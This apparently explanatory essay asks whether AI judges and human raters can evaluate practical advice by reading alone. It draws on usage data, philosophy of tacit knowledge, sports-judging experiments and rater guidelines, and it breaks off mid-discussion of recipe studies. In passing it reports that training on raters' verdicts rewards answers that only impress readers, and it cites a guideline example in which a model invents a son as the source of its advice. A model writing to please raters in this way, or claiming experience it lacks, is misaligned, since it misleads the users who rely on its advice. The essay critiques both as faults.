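# Can AI judges evaluate advice on cooking, repair, exercise, symptoms and care?

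## Why is practical advice hard to judge from the page?

Practical advice consists of instructions for someone to carry out, such as a recipe, a phone repair, an exercise plan, or a way to lift a frail parent out of a chair. Many people now get such advice from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. The companies that build these chatbots and the researchers who compare them mostly judge answers by having a person or another model read them. Reading works well enough for a translation or a sum, where nearly everything that matters is on the page, but much of what matters about a recipe happens when someone cooks it.

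### How much practical advice people ask for

The largest body of evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of about 1.1 million sampled messages that users sent between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories without any researcher reading them, and the team compared the model's choices with human ones on a public collection of chats. How-to advice, meaning step-by-step guidance on performing a task or learning a skill, made up 8.5% of messages. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a share of conversations, but the original counts messages. Based on the paper's total of 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, that share would be more than 220 million how-to messages daily.

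The 8.5% figure for how-to advice is a poor measure of advice about physical tasks, because it includes requests that aren't physical and leaves out some that are. The study's examples of how-to requests include turning off a screensaver and connecting to wifi, as well as replacing a flat tyre and cleaning hardwood floors. Cooking is counted under Seeking Information, with factual questions and product searches. Health and fitness are in a separate category with beauty and self-care. That category, how-to advice, tutoring and creative ideas make up a larger group called Practical Guidance, which accounts for 28.3% of messages according to co-author David Deming's newsletter, forklightning. Subtracting 8.5% for how-to advice and 10.2% for tutoring leaves a little under 10% for the health category and creative ideas combined.

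Newer figures, which OpenAI published on 26 October 2026, are similar. They are based on a million messages a month and use the same classifying instructions. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found in the files that Practical Guidance rose from 26.1% of messages in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026. It has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. Recipes still cannot be separated from other information seeking, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* pointed out. The same article found that the new release and the 2025 paper differ by almost six percentage points on the share of information seeking in mid-2025. OpenAI had published no explanation for the gap, so all these shares are best read as approximate.

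The figures leave out some users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves, though OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at more than a billion. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reported a separate OpenAI estimate that more than 5% of all messages concern health care, including insurance and billing as well as symptoms and treatment. A second paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), looked at conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Writing and technical help dominated there at first, but practical guidance and information seeking had overtaken them by 2025.

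Chatterji and colleagues distinguish Seeking Information from Practical Guidance. Seeking Information covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Practical Guidance includes advice tailored to the user, such as a training plan that fits one runner's goals and current fitness. Anyone can check the qualifying times against the organiser's list, but there is no similar reference for checking whether the plan suits that runner.

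### Where the verdicts come from

Human raters are people whom a company or research team pays or asks to judge answers. Often, a rater sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public platform, ranks models using many such choices. Raters may also score a single answer or list its faults.

An AI judge is a model that does the same job. Its prompt contains the question, one or more answers, and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful one". Without further guidance, the model applies whatever standard it learned in training. To make the standard explicit, the prompt can include a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must cover, with a mark for each. It can also include a reference answer, which the test's makers consider correct, for the judge to compare the others against. Many AI judges receive only text, but multimodal judges also take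 images, video or sound.

Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low price. Chang and colleagues paid about $3,600 for three people to judge 200 sets of instructions, and about $15 to run GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on 7,000 sets.

Averaged over many questions, the scores are used to rank models, and they also guide training. Chatterji and colleagues describe several methods for the stage that turns a word predictor into a chatbot. Developers can give the model ideal responses to imitate, reward it according to grades from another model trained to judge quality, or reward it using a function that checks its answers against the true ones, which suits arithmetic. No such function can check whether a loaf will rise, so training on practical advice depends largely on the grading model. In the classic version, human raters compare pairs of answers, the grading model learns to predict their choices,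 and training gradually shifts the chatbot towards answers that the grading model scores highly. A fault that neither the raters nor the grading model can detect doesn't lower the chatbot's reward, so this part of the training doesn't remove it. Training will also produce more of any feature that impresses readers, even if it makes no difference in the kitchen.

People and models can both rate advice that nobody has tried. The alternative is for someone to follow the advice and record the result. The usual check of an AI judge is how often its verdicts match those of human raters. If those raters also only read the advice, high agreement shows that the model judges the text much as they do, but both could still be wrong about whether the advice works.

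Users also judge advice, and their verdicts can seem to be based more on trying it than they are. Chatterji and colleagues ran a classifier that looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, and by July 2025 it found more than four times as many good exchanges as bad ones. But the user may well send that message before trying anything. A tally of good and bad exchanges therefore mixes reactions to the text, such as "Thanks, that's clear", with far more informative reports of what happened when the user followed the advice, such as "I did all that and the car still won't start".

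### Know-how and tacit knowledge

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Knowing-that is knowledge of facts, which people can show by stating them, for example that yeast is alive and that salt slows it down. Knowing-how is an ability, which people show by using it. Someone who can recite every rule of kneading may still knead badly, and a good baker may be unable to recite any. Practical know-how is the kind of knowing-how that people gain largely through practice.

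Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called a related idea tacit knowledge. It is knowledge that a skilled person uses but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that people know more than they can tell. Most of us, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how we recognise it. The distinction between "has not" and "cannot" matters for written advice because knowledge that has simply gone unsaid can still be written down. A baker who always wets her hands before touching sticky dough may never have mentioned it, but would if somebody asked. It is harder for her to explain how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. She can call it springy or silky, but those words will mean most to people who have already felt it.

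A language model has read many descriptions of baking, so it has plenty of material for learning facts about it. So does a human rater who has read cookbooks but never baked. Whether experience of baking improves a rater's verdict is a separate, empirical question.

### Four ways for advice to fail

Advice can go wrong on the page or after it, and a reader's chances of noticing differ accordingly.

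| How the advice fails | What a reader has to go on |
|---|---|
| It states something false | The false sentence itself, provided the reader knows better |
| It omits a step or a quantity | A gap that nothing marks; the reader must know what belongs there or have a reference answer |
| This person, with these hands and tools, cannot do it | Nothing, unless the person described their situation when asking |
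| The person does it correctly and it still does not work | Nothing; the failure shows only in the result |

False statements are visible in the text. Omissions are visible in a weaker sense, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The other two problems depend on a particular person and a particular outcome, which the text doesn't describe unless someone has included them.

In an invented example, someone who has never baked asks a chatbot how to make a white loaf by hand. The answer lists 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 7 g of dried yeast and 10 g of salt, then gives steps that include kneading the dough "until smooth".

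Suppose the answer also says to dissolve the yeast in boiling water, which would kill it. A baker will object, and so will any reader who knows this. An AI judge has probably seen this fact in hundreds of recipes. There is little reason to expect the baker and the reader to disagree about an error like this.

If a bread recipe lists salt but never says when to add it, a careful reader can find the omission by comparing the ingredients with the steps, without knowing anything about bread. The gap in "knead until smooth" is harder to find. Someone who has never kneaded dough would accept the instruction, because it seems to say clearly when to stop. A baker would mark it as vague, because dough can look smooth on the outside and still tear when pulled. The baker would want a second sign, such as a small piece stretching thin enough to let light through before it breaks.

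Advice can also work better than it looks on the page. A strict reader might object that an answer says to knead dough "until smooth" without giving a time. This reader would probably prefer a rival answer that says "knead for 10 minutes", and a rubric with a mark for stating times would push an AI judge in the same direction. A baker might still choose "until smooth", vague as it is, because an experienced baker and a beginner will produce different doughs in ten minutes, and checking the dough allows for that difference better than a fixed time does. The reader has mistaken precision for quality, which is easy to do when only reading the advice, because in many recipes a missing time is a fault.

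Even correct and complete instructions can fail a beginner. The beginner may have arthritis and be unable to knead for more than two minutes. Or the dough, which is fairly wet at these quantities, may stick to the beginner's inexperienced fingers, and the beginner may add flour by the handful until it stops, which makes a heavy loaf. If the beginner had mentioned the arthritis, a human rater or an AI judge could have objected and asked for a method that needs no kneading. Otherwise, a baker who only reads the answer has the same text as everyone else, plus perhaps some memory of where beginners get stuck. A baker standing in the same kitchen would see the trouble within a minute. So a baker who watches someone follow the advice can judge it differently from someone who only reads it, even if the reader is the same baker.

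A beginner can follow every step of a bread recipe and still bake a flat loaf, perhaps because the yeast was old or the kitchen was so cold that the dough needed twice the time to rise. Someone reading the recipe may approve it, and so may the baker, because the problem only becomes visible in the loaf. Even then, one loaf is weak evidence, since a sound recipe can fail once through bad luck and a poor one can succeed. Results can also mislead when the advice is about the body. Back pain often eases whatever a person does about it, so someone who follows a useless exercise plan may recover and recommend it.

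This failure can become an omission that a judge can spot by reading alone. Once somebody has traced the flat loaf to the cold kitchen, they can add a line about temperature to the recipe. A judge with the improved recipe as its reference answer can then notice if the next chatbot answer lacks that line.

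## Does having done a thing make someone a better judge of it?

The baker in the bread example objected to "knead until smooth" because she had handled dough that looked smooth and then tore. Her objection suggests that people can judge practical advice properly only if they have done the thing themselves. If so, a human rater who has never baked is a poor judge of bread recipes, and a language model, which cannot bake, will never be a good one. Several philosophers have argued for something close to this view, and two sociologists have argued against it. Psychologists have tested athletes, sports judges and people who give advice, and their results support some versions of the view much better than others.

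### The argument that judges need practice

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle separated knowing-how from knowing-that and argued that a person needs some skill at a thing to follow intelligently what a skilled performer is doing. In one of his examples, a competent critic of embroidery has to know how to sew. The critic judges the stitches by the same standards the embroiderer applies in making them. Ryle thought people acquire these standards by practising, and that memorising statements about sewing can't replace practice.

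He also argued against reducing skill to rules. People can consult rules badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't fit the case. So if doing something intelligently always required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. At some point the person must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule. A judge who scores recipes with a rubric has the same problem. The rubric may ask for a clear sign that the dough is ready, but the judge still has to decide whether "until smooth" is clear enough.

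In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi called the practical rules of a craft maxims and held that they are useful only to people who already have some grasp of the craft. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance by steering along a series of curves. Polanyi's rule is that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. If written advice generally works this way, someone who has never kneaded dough misses part of what "until smooth" means, and so cannot tell how well it would guide a beginner.

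Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, gave the body a larger role. He argued that computers cannot act intelligently because they have no bodies. One of his examples was a chair, which makes sense as a chair to creatures that can sit. He and his brother Stuart also described five stages of skill. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, while an expert sees what the situation calls for without working through rules. By this account, a judge who ticks off points on a list is working like a novice.

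None of the three worked out how much practice a judge would need. Ryle asked only for some competence. A human rater can meet that requirement fairly easily, since many people have baked at least once, but it is much harder for a language model to meet.

### Learning a craft from its talk

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He never built apparatus or did their calculations, but by the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a craft or science without the ability to practise it. He calls the ability to practise it contributory expertise.

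Collins and his colleague Robert Evans turned this experience into a reply to Dreyfus. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) accept that a community has to practise an activity to have a language for it. If nobody kneaded dough, there would be no words for how dough feels. But they deny that every speaker has to have kneaded it. They claim that someone who talks with bakers for long enough can come to understand baking well enough to make technical judgements as good as a baker's, without learning to bake. Their answer to the chair example is that a creature that could not sit could still learn to recognise chairs if it grew up among people who talk about them and could learn to talk as they do.

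Collins and Evans's main human case is Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back and a sense of both. Collins answered that it was striking how much she had learned with so little bodily ability. The case can't do much more to support either side because, as Collins and Evans admit, Sacks was writing for another purpose and his account is not reliable evidence on the point.

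Collins and Evans's boldest version of the claim is the strong interactional hypothesis, that a person with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They present it as a conjecture, and now think it needs changing to account for how some conditions people are born with affect early brain development.

Collins and Evans believe that interactional expertise is found throughout ordinary social life, and some of their examples involve judging other people's work. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that scientists who review a paper have rarely done the exact work it reports, and that managers of large projects choose between technologies they don't build. The committees he watched made technical decisions by talking. They did no experiments or calculations in their meetings,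 and at most someone reported the result of a calculation. Even practitioners in a large field have practised only one or two of its specialities, so they too rely on talk to understand the rest.

A conversation from 2000 shows what Collins means. Barry Barish, then director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, was planning detectors with arms four kilometres long. He told Collins that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level the large machines needed, and that their longer arms would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which the large machines would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that some noise might depend on the set-up, though he regarded this as a tedious technical matter and not a fundamental threat. Collins could not have built the machine, but he had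 found a real gap in the plan for it, using arguments he had learned from a dissenting LIGO scientist.

This is one conversation, which Collins selected and annotated, and it followed years of contact with the field. He had less success when he later tried to work out principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, an attempt that Collins and Evans call futile and perhaps misguided. They also warn that reading a clear explanation of a science can make people think they understand it when they do not. A rater who has read several good cookbooks could easily make the same mistake about bread.

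The philosophers Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins had put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same footing, which risked making the idea less useful. The objection matters for human raters, because knowing that someone belongs to such a broad category would help little in deciding whether they can judge a recipe. Collins and Evans later gave a similar warning against using the term to justify someone's contribution to a technical debate without separate grounds for thinking the person has the expertise.

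### Testing talk with the imitation game

The Cardiff group tested interactional expertise by adapting the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing modelled his test for machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who has the experience in question and one who pretends to have it. The judge, who normally has the experience too, decides from the answers which is which. In the Cardiff games, a judge typically asked six to eight questions. If judges do no better than guessing, the pretenders have evidently learned to talk like people who have the experience.

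The first experiments involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be good at pretending to have normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reported that judges could not tell them from people who did have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found more generally that judges could not distinguish practitioners from pretenders who knew a group's language well, but could pick out pretenders who did not.

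The group then turned to blindness, expecting to find the point where talk alone stopped being enough. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) recounts that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. This is probably because blind people live surrounded by sighted people's talk, while most sighted people seldom hear blind people discuss their lives. Collins and Evans say they had not really believed their own strong hypothesis and that the blind participants' success surprised them. The experiment's statistics need some caution because some people took part in several roles and the analysis treated their results as independent.

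Arsal and colleagues, who work outside the Cardiff group, modified the game to make the judges' task more like a rater's. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they would be thinking while crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. New participants then read the transcripts one at a time and marked each as genuine or imitated. These judges included blind people, sighted people who rarely met blind people, and sighted specialists who had spent their working lives training blind people to get about. The team concluded that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge through the kind of immersion the specialists had. However, the transcripts came from only 16 people, and the judges were asked whether each speaker was genuine, not whether following the description would get a blind person safely across the road.

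Collins took the test himself after nearly a decade among the physicists, and he passed. The rules helped him, because the judges could not ask for mathematics or algebra, the questioner avoided personal matters such as the name of a PhD supervisor, and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. These rules suited a test of whether he understood the substance of the field. But the imitation game compares one person's words with another's, so passing it shows that someone can answer as a practitioner would, which is not quite the same as being able to find the fault in a stranger's instructions. The claim that interactional experts also judge well rests mainly on what Collins saw in committees, where nobody scored the decisions against later results.

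### Does a language model have interactional expertise?

Collins has resisted the conclusion that a chatbot is a perfect interactional expert, even though it can talk fluently about kneading without ever having kneaded. His reason differed from Dreyfus's. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Collins accepted that a speaker can do without a human-like body, but held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, that is, brought up in or absorbed into a community.

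In 2016, Collins described fluent speech by computers as a distant dream. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges startling improvements in how they handle language and says they could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He objects that they have no moral compass and produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He treats fluency in people as a sign of long contact with experts who would have corrected their mistakes. A model's fluency is weaker evidence of such correction if it can sound just as fluent when it is wrong.

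Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large language models and scientific discourse* that models improve on particular puzzles because people have since written about those puzzles, or because developers have added corrections by hand, and not because the models reason better. They gave a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors, to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two panels answered very differently. They expect the models to catch up as discussion of the new version spreads. They also describe "overshadowing", in which models miss a small change that makes the usual answer to a question nonsensical, because the settled writing on the original question is so dominant.

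Overshadowing would be a serious fault in an AI judge of practical advice. If someone with arthritis asks how to make bread, the standard recipe with ten minutes of kneading is the wrong answer, but a judge that follows the dominant pattern might prefer it because so many cookbooks contain it. Collins and Thorne did not test models as judges, and a model that overlooks a twist in a puzzle may still notice arthritis in a question. Their examples suggest a risk to check for but don't show how often it occurs.

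In Collins's 2016 scheme, primary source knowledge seems to describe language models better than interactional expertise does. It is the knowledge of an outsider who reads a field's journals without meeting its members. Collins argues that such a reader cannot really understand what a paper means, because that depends on its place among the people who work in the field. Experts ignore some papers that look to an outsider like all the others in the journal. But models have read much more than journals, including forum threads where home bakers complain about recipes that failed. These threads are closer to shop talk and include some of the corrections that a newcomer among bakers would hear. Collins's theory does not establish whether reading them amounts to immersion, which is a matter of degree.

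### How much of the body comes through in text

Psychologists have measured part of this by asking thousands of people to rate how strongly they associate a word with each sense and each part of the body. "Flower", for example, should score high for smell and low for movements of the torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini 1.0 to rate about 4,400 words under nearly the same instructions. Because the models replied that they had no bodies, the team asked them how human beings experience each word.

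The team then tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. Of the 18 dimensions, six covered the senses, five covered movements of different parts of the body, and seven, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, did not refer directly to the senses or movement.

| What the words were rated on | Comparisons in which models showed no shortfall |
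|---|---|
| Pleasantness, concreteness and other dimensions not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| The senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movements of parts of the body | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement, and the other three models had none. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement should be especially hard because people seldom describe their movements in words, and because understanding a movement may depend on having made it. The first explanation resembles tacit knowledge that people just haven't put into words, which more writing could fix, while the second is closer to Dreyfus's view.

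GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, so the team looked at where GPT-4 had improved. It had gained most on the dimensions that people associate strongly with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. The figure was about 26% when the team compared Gemini, which had also learned from images, with the text-only PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch and on actions of the hands and arms. On both, it agreed with individual people at least as well as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 fell well short. Photographs and captions evidently carry some information about how things feel and what hands do with them. But taste and movements of the torso have almost no connection with sight in the human ratings, so pictures should help less there.

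The comparison cannot show that images caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and the companies have published too little about how they trained their models for outsiders to separate the effects. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in 2023. They later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, performed about as well as GPT-4, but models have changed a lot since then. Larger models tend to match people more closely when researchers ask them directly for sensory ratings, but they still seem to use that knowledge less than people do when nobody asks for it. A prompt that says only "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't ask an AI judge for sensory knowledge. Adding a rubric question about whether a beginner could tell by touch when to stop might lead the judge to use more of that knowledge, though none of these studies tested this.

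Rating the word "dough" for touch is a very different task from judging a bread recipe. Poor scores for movement show a gap in what models have learned about words. To conclude that this gap leads to bad verdicts on advice, we would also need to know whether people who have the bodily experience judge better than people who lack it.

### Predicting a movement

The best evidence that practice matters comes from basketball. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed film of a man taking free throws, stopped it, and asked viewers whether the ball would go in. The viewers were 10 professional players, 5 coaches, 5 sports journalists and 10 students who did not play, according to Scientific American's *Basketball players beat sportswriters in this prediction game*. The coaches and journalists had watched an amount of basketball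 comparable to the players, so comparing these groups separates the effect of playing from that of watching better than comparing players with students would.

The players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than everyone else. According to the magazine, they were nearly twice as accurate as the journalists. Their advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, when the only clue was how his body moved.

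The researchers also stimulated the viewers' brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response in their muscles, which indicates how ready the brain is to move them. Watching basketball shots raised the response in both players and experienced watchers. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, only the players' hand muscles reacted in anticipation of a miss. The researchers concluded that such fine-tuned responses develop only through extensive practice.

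The study compared only five coaches and five journalists, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also could not rule out that people who are unusually good at reading movement are more likely to become professionals. But later studies of other athletes have had similar results, and the timing of the players' advantage fits well with the explanation that doing a movement helps people predict how it will turn out. It is reasonable to accept that explanation. The finding has limited implications for written advice, which contains no movement to watch. It is more relevant to a physiotherapist watching a client lift a box than to a rater reading about lifting.

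### Judging a performance

Gymnastics judges see the whole performance and have to score it, so they need to do more than predict. In 2012, the sports psychologist Alexandra Pizzera tested whether having done a skill helps them judge it. She had 58 judges score videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves judged better than those who could not. By itself, this result looks like good support for Ryle's claim that a competent critic of embroidery must know how to sew.

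A later experiment did not find the same advantage. For *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), Pizzera, Möller and Plessner asked 35 judges to score 21 gymnasts performing a skill on the vault, and recorded where the judges looked. They compared the judges by licence level and by whether they could do the vault themselves. Judges with a higher licence scored more accurately, but being able to do the vault made no difference to accuracy.

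Being able to do the vault did seem to affect where judges looked. Judges who could do it watched the gymnasts in much the same way as the highly licensed judges, but paid more attention to the feet. So practice may teach people where to look without improving their final scores, at least when training in judging can teach the same thing. The second experiment was smaller and used a different apparatus, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Together, the two results give weak and mixed support to the idea that performers judge performance better. Training as a judge had the clearer effect in the second experiment, which fits Collins's view better than Ryle's.

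### Judging advice

Judging advice requires estimating what someone else will do with it. Skilled performers might be good at this because they know what matters, or bad at it because they no longer notice what beginners find hard. In the closest large experiments, performers gave advice but did not rate anyone else's.

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) had adults play games after receiving advice from earlier players. The series had 8,693 participants. It included four studies, with tasks ranging from word puzzles to throwing darts, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Experts don't always give better advice*. The researchers knew how well each adviser had played and how well each recipient went on to play, so they could measure the advice's effect. Recipients of the best players' advice did no better than recipients of other players' advice.

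Participants still believed that the best players' advice had helped them more, even though nobody had told them how well their adviser had played. The researchers traced this belief to the amount of advice. The best players gave more of it, and recipients apparently assumed that more advice was better advice. The study thus directly measured the gap between how good advice seems and how much it helps, in people who had just tried it. Their mistake is understandable, since someone who has received one set of tips cannot know how they would have played with another.

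A human rater who only reads the tips has even less information. If raters make the same mistake, training on their choices will favour longer lists. The experiment did not test raters or models, but it gives a good reason to measure whether either favours longer lists.

The tasks were short, and most practical advice isn't about winning a game. The Psychologist noted that people with more time to absorb a long list of suggestions might eventually have benefited from it. Levari and colleagues also caution that an adviser's performance may sometimes indicate how good the advice is. A novice surgeon, for instance, should still prefer advice from surgeons. But the results do undermine the assumption that people who are good at a task are also good at telling others how to do it.

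A teacher who has seen where many beginners' loaves go wrong may judge a beginner's recipe better than a prize-winning baker who has never taught, even if the teacher isn't an outstanding baker. The mobility specialists in Arsal and colleagues' experiment had similar second-hand experience. This comparison hasn't been tested directly, and neither has the broader claim that doing a thing makes people better judges of advice about it. None of these experiments had practitioners and non-practitioners rate the same instructions and then checked the ratings against the results other people got by following those instructions. For now, hiring bakers to rate bread recipes is a sensible precaution, but there is little direct evidence for it.

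## How often do human raters try the advice they rate?

Published accounts of human rating almost never describe raters trying the advice, for example by baking bread from the recipes they rate. Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2026), in *Losses that Cook*, even told the three cooks who compared their recipes not to cook them. There seems to be no published figure for how often raters carry out a try-out, a test in which somebody follows the advice and records the result. The best evidence is what individual teams have published about their instructions, their raters and how long a rating took.

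### What raters are told to do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes an excerpt from OpenAI's guide for the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters saw a user's request with several answers and judged how helpful, truthful and harmless each answer was. Harm included damage to equipment and property, and one example of harmless behaviour was not giving "bad real-world advice", so OpenAI did want raters to catch a repair tip that would wreck a phone. But the excerpt doesn't tell them to look anything up or test anything. For borderline cases, it suggests asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help, which a rater can answer sincerely without knowing whether the advice works.

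On screen, raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. Only 3.9% of the test requests asked for advice. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Helpfulness and truthfulness are hard to separate in a repair tip, because a false tip doesn't help anyone. A rater who only reads the tip can see that it looks helpful, and helpfulness was the top priority in labelling the training data.

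For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, raters held their own conversations with a model, asking it for help or advice. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the better one. Since the raters wrote the questions, some may have been asking about a real problem, with the broken appliance in front of them. But they had to choose an answer before the conversation could continue, which encouraged them to judge on first reading.

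Anthropic largely let raters decide what counted as helpful. Its more detailed instructions asked them to check specific claims and to distrust web links and statistics, but the researchers did not expect much checking. They found that raters often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. If raters often skipped a check that takes one click, probably few of them would spend an afternoon trying a recipe.

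One of the worked examples in Anthropic's guide is advice on introducing a new dog to a cat. A bad answer recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal and supports this with an invented statistic. A second answer recommends a slow, controlled introduction, which the guide treats as correct, but says the tip came from the assistant's son, who is good with animals. The guide marks this answer as misleading because a model has no son. The best answer gives much the same advice without mentioning a son, adds that each animal needs a safe place to retreat to, and suggests professional help for serious problems.

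Raters learn from this example to notice invented facts, invented experience and overconfidence, all of which they can find by reading. But to recognise the feeding advice as bad, they have to know something about cats and dogs already, or look it up. Cody also shows why signs of experience are less useful in a chatbot's answer than in a person's. A recipe writer's claim to have baked a loaf twenty times is a reason to trust the recipe, provided it's true, but a chatbot can make the same claim without having baked anything.

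Mercor, a company that recruits raters, has an undated sample guide called *Example RLHF guidelines*. Under the guide, raters write a request on an assigned topic and rank the answers by helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness. OpenAI also put helpfulness above accuracy when it collected training data. Mercor's guide requires raters to explain their ranking in detail, which may make them read more closely and gives the developers something to check.

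*Uni-RLHF* (2024) went a little further. Its raters watched pairs of video clips of programs at work and chose the clip in which the program did more to achieve the goal. When the clips came from Atari games, the researchers asked raters to play for at least ten minutes beforehand, so that they understood what the game required. The raters didn't test the particular moves they were judging, but the practice gave them a little of the competence that Ryle thought a critic needs. Raters of bread recipes could likewise make one batch of dough before they start.

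### How teams choose raters

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists four selection criteria. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and write good replies to sensitive requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. None of the criteria concerns practical skills. Almost 90% of the 19 raters who answered a survey had a university degree, but a degree doesn't show whether someone has practical skills.

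Anthropic selected raters for their writing because it guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good at choosing between answers. It therefore spot-checked their conversations and not their choices. At one stage, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', they agreed about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as poor agreement compared with similar projects.

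The same paper describes the more common way to control quality. Researchers carefully review a small set of examples and record the right verdicts, called golden labels. They mix these examples into the raters' work and check how often each rater's verdicts match the labels. Anthropic found this method hard to apply to open-ended conversations, partly because choosing between answers got harder as the conversations became more sophisticated. Raters who often discussed difficult subjects therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, even if they were doing good work.

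Golden labels are especially weak for practical advice because the researchers who write them usually haven't tried the advice either. Suppose they decide that "knead for 10 minutes" is better than "knead until smooth". A rater who has baked for years and prefers the second instruction will get a lower score for it. Checking raters against golden labels makes their ratings more consistent, but it can also remove disagreements that come from experience.

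Chang and colleagues built a test of how well models write step-by-step instructions, and used human raters to check the AI judge that scores it. They removed instructions that required specialist knowledge before giving 200 sets to three raters. This was fair to the raters, who were recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. But the full test has 7,000 sets of instructions, 500 from each of 14 topics, including industrial work and electronics. The team's figures for how well AI judges match people come only from material that non-specialists could handle, so they are poor evidence that a judge can spot a mistake in a procedure for waterproofing a basement.

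### Cooks who rated recipes by reading them

In two recent studies, people with cooking experience compared AI recipes by reading them rather than cooking them, even though recipes should be the easiest practical advice to try. Most people have a kitchen, and many dishes take under an hour.

Ottoborgo and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model on recipes for pasta, rice dishes and sandwiches. One learned in the standard way, by predicting the next piece of text. The other was also penalized when its ingredients and other important details strayed from the original recipe. Three volunteers from the team's own circle then compared 64 pairs of recipes without knowing which version had written which. The team called them experts. They were a hobby cook, a professional pastry chef, and a baker and pizza maker who had also cooked in restaurants. At least the pastry chef was rating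 food outside their trade, and may not have cooked much rice.

The volunteers were instructed to choose the recipe they preferred, assuming that a home cook would make it. They were to consider whether the ingredients, quantities, times, temperatures and steps were plausible, and to mark any errors. They were also warned that some recipes might be unsafe and should not be cooked as written. That warning was sensible for the output of an experimental model, and reading is a good way to catch dangerous recipes before anyone makes them. But the warning also meant that the volunteers had to judge the recipes by imagining the cooking.

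The three raters preferred the new version in 62% of their judgements and the standard version in 11%, and called the rest ties. All three agreed on the overall verdict for 48 of the 64 pairs. They marked 46 errors in the standard version's recipes and 15 in the new version's, with particularly large drops in missing ingredients, wrong quantities and steps that did not match the rest of the recipe.

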